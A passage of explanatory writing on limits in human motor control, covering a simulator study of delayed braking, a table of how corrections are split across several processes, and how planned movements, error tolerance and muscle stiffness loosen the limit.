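Corrections may also have to wait for responses that have nothing to do with the process. *Central interference in driving* (Levy, Pashler and Boer, 2006) tested this with braking, which most drivers have practised for years. Forty students in a driving simulator followed another car and braked as soon as its brake lights came on. They were told not to slow down gradually. From time to time they also had to report how many times a light had flashed or a tone had sounded, by pressing a key on the steering wheel or saying "one"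 or "two".

People braked later the closer together the two signals came. *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (Association for Psychological Science, 2006) reports that they braked 174 ms later when the signals coincided than when they were 350 ms apart. A car going 65 miles an hour travels another 16 feet (about 5 metres) in those 174 ms. The interval affected people's answers to the flashes and tones much less.

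The delay remained when people spoke instead of pressing a key, even when the signal was a tone. A queue for choosing responses can therefore explain the delay, but competition for the eyes or hands can't. The full delay may be longer than 174 ms, because the comparison doesn't rule out that braking was still slightly late at 350 ms.

The experiment shows that the refractory delay affects braking despite everyday practice. It is less informative about steering, because pressing the brake when a light comes on is a separate response to a separate signal, much like a laboratory keypress, whereas a driver in a crosswind adjusts a movement already under way. If small steering adjustments don't need a new choice, answering a passenger might delay an emergency swerve but not those adjustments.

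### Several processes at once

If all new corrections go through one queue, a person looking after several processes has to divide the same rate among them. Pashler describes the choice of actions as a "stubborn bottleneck", and the simplest assumption is that it serves each process in turn. At two corrections a second, equal shares would give:

| Number of processes | Corrections per second for each | Time between corrections to each | Sampling ceiling for each | Growth of a 0.92-second fall between corrections |
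|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 s | 1 Hz | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 1 | 1 s | 0.5 Hz | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 s | 0.33 Hz | 5.1 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 s | 0.25 Hz | 8.8 times |

The correction rate for each process is inversely proportional to the number of processes, but the error in an unstable process grows exponentially with the gap between corrections. Going from one process to four makes the gap four times as long and the error growth about five times as large. Reaction time adds further growth in every row.

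Dividing corrections equally between processes is rarely the best choice. A person who can make two corrections a second could devote 1.6 of them to an unstable process and 0.4 to a slow, stable one. They would then correct the unstable process every 625 ms instead of every second, and its error would double between corrections instead of tripling.

The table leaves out the time it takes to look from one display to another and recall what each process needs, so the real rates could be lower. They could also be higher if one action corrects two processes, or if some corrections bypass the queue. Oytam and colleagues showed in 2005 that people can control two independent second-order systems at the same time, so a shared limit doesn't confine people to one process. This is still compatible with dividing corrections between the systems, since a system that drifts slowly may need only one correction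 a second.

### What loosens the limit

The limits above apply only to changes that people can't foresee, because a plan can include the predictable ones. Position readings taken twice a second can capture changes only up to 1 Hz, but someone who has learned a target's regular 2 Hz swing can produce it as a continuous movement. They then need to correct only the difference between the plan and the target. If the swing slowly speeds up, for example, one correction every second or two might be enough to keep in time.

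Larger planned corrections help for a similar reason. Suppose a steady wind pushes a dot at 10 mm a second. A person who corrects only its position, twice a second, has to remove 5 mm of error each time. If the person instead holds the joystick over far enough to cancel the wind, the error stops growing. Even if they misjudge the wind by 20%, the dot drifts at only 2 mm a second and takes 2.5 seconds to go 5 mm off target, so one correction replaces five. However, a larger plan is wrong for longer if the wind suddenly drops.

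How often a person must correct a process also depends on how much error they can tolerate. If a process drifts unpredictably at up to 10 mm a second, keeping it within 5 mm takes about two corrections a second, while keeping it within 20 mm takes one every two seconds. A wide road is easier to follow than a narrow one partly because the driver can leave more errors uncorrected.

A process that is stable by itself gives a person the most time, because its errors shrink without any correction. If its time constant were 0.92 seconds, a 10 mm error would shrink to 5.5 mm during a 550 ms wait and to 4.1 mm by the end of the reaction that followed, while the same error in the unstable system could grow to 24 mm in the same time.

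People can sometimes make an unstable process stable by stiffening their muscles. Stiff muscles resist a push immediately, without feedback through the brain. In Morasso's force-field example, where the error would grow 36-fold during an ordinary delay, people succeeded by tensing opposing arm muscles. In the experiment with the mass on springs, people could choose between stiffness and feedback. The springs grew stiffer as they stretched, so holding the hands more than 11 cm apart kept the mass stable, but each hand then had to pull with at least 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Holding the hands close together took little force, but people then had to correct every deviation by feedback. After training, 60% chose stiffness and 40% chose feedback, and both groups quickly learned to switch when told about the alternative.

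*Strategy Switching in the Stabilization of Unstable Dynamics* describes the same trade-off between stiffness and feedback. Stiffness counters fast disturbances but takes more effort, which makes the muscles noisier. Feedback takes less effort but responds late. According to the paper, intermittent feedback is more robust than continuous feedback, provided the object doesn't fall too fast.

Stiffness alone can't keep a standing person upright, because the Achilles tendon stretches too easily however hard the calf muscles pull. Morasso cites two measurements of ankle stiffness, at 69% and 91% of what a person would need to stay up without active correction. Partial stiffness still slows the fall. The time constant of the fall is proportional to 1/√(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the necessary stiffness that the ankle supplies. If the time constant were 0.35 seconds with no stiffness, it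 would be 0.63 seconds at 69% and 1.17 seconds at 91%. During a 550 ms wait, a deviation would then grow by a factor of 4.8 with no stiffness, 2.4 at 69% and 1.6 at 91%.
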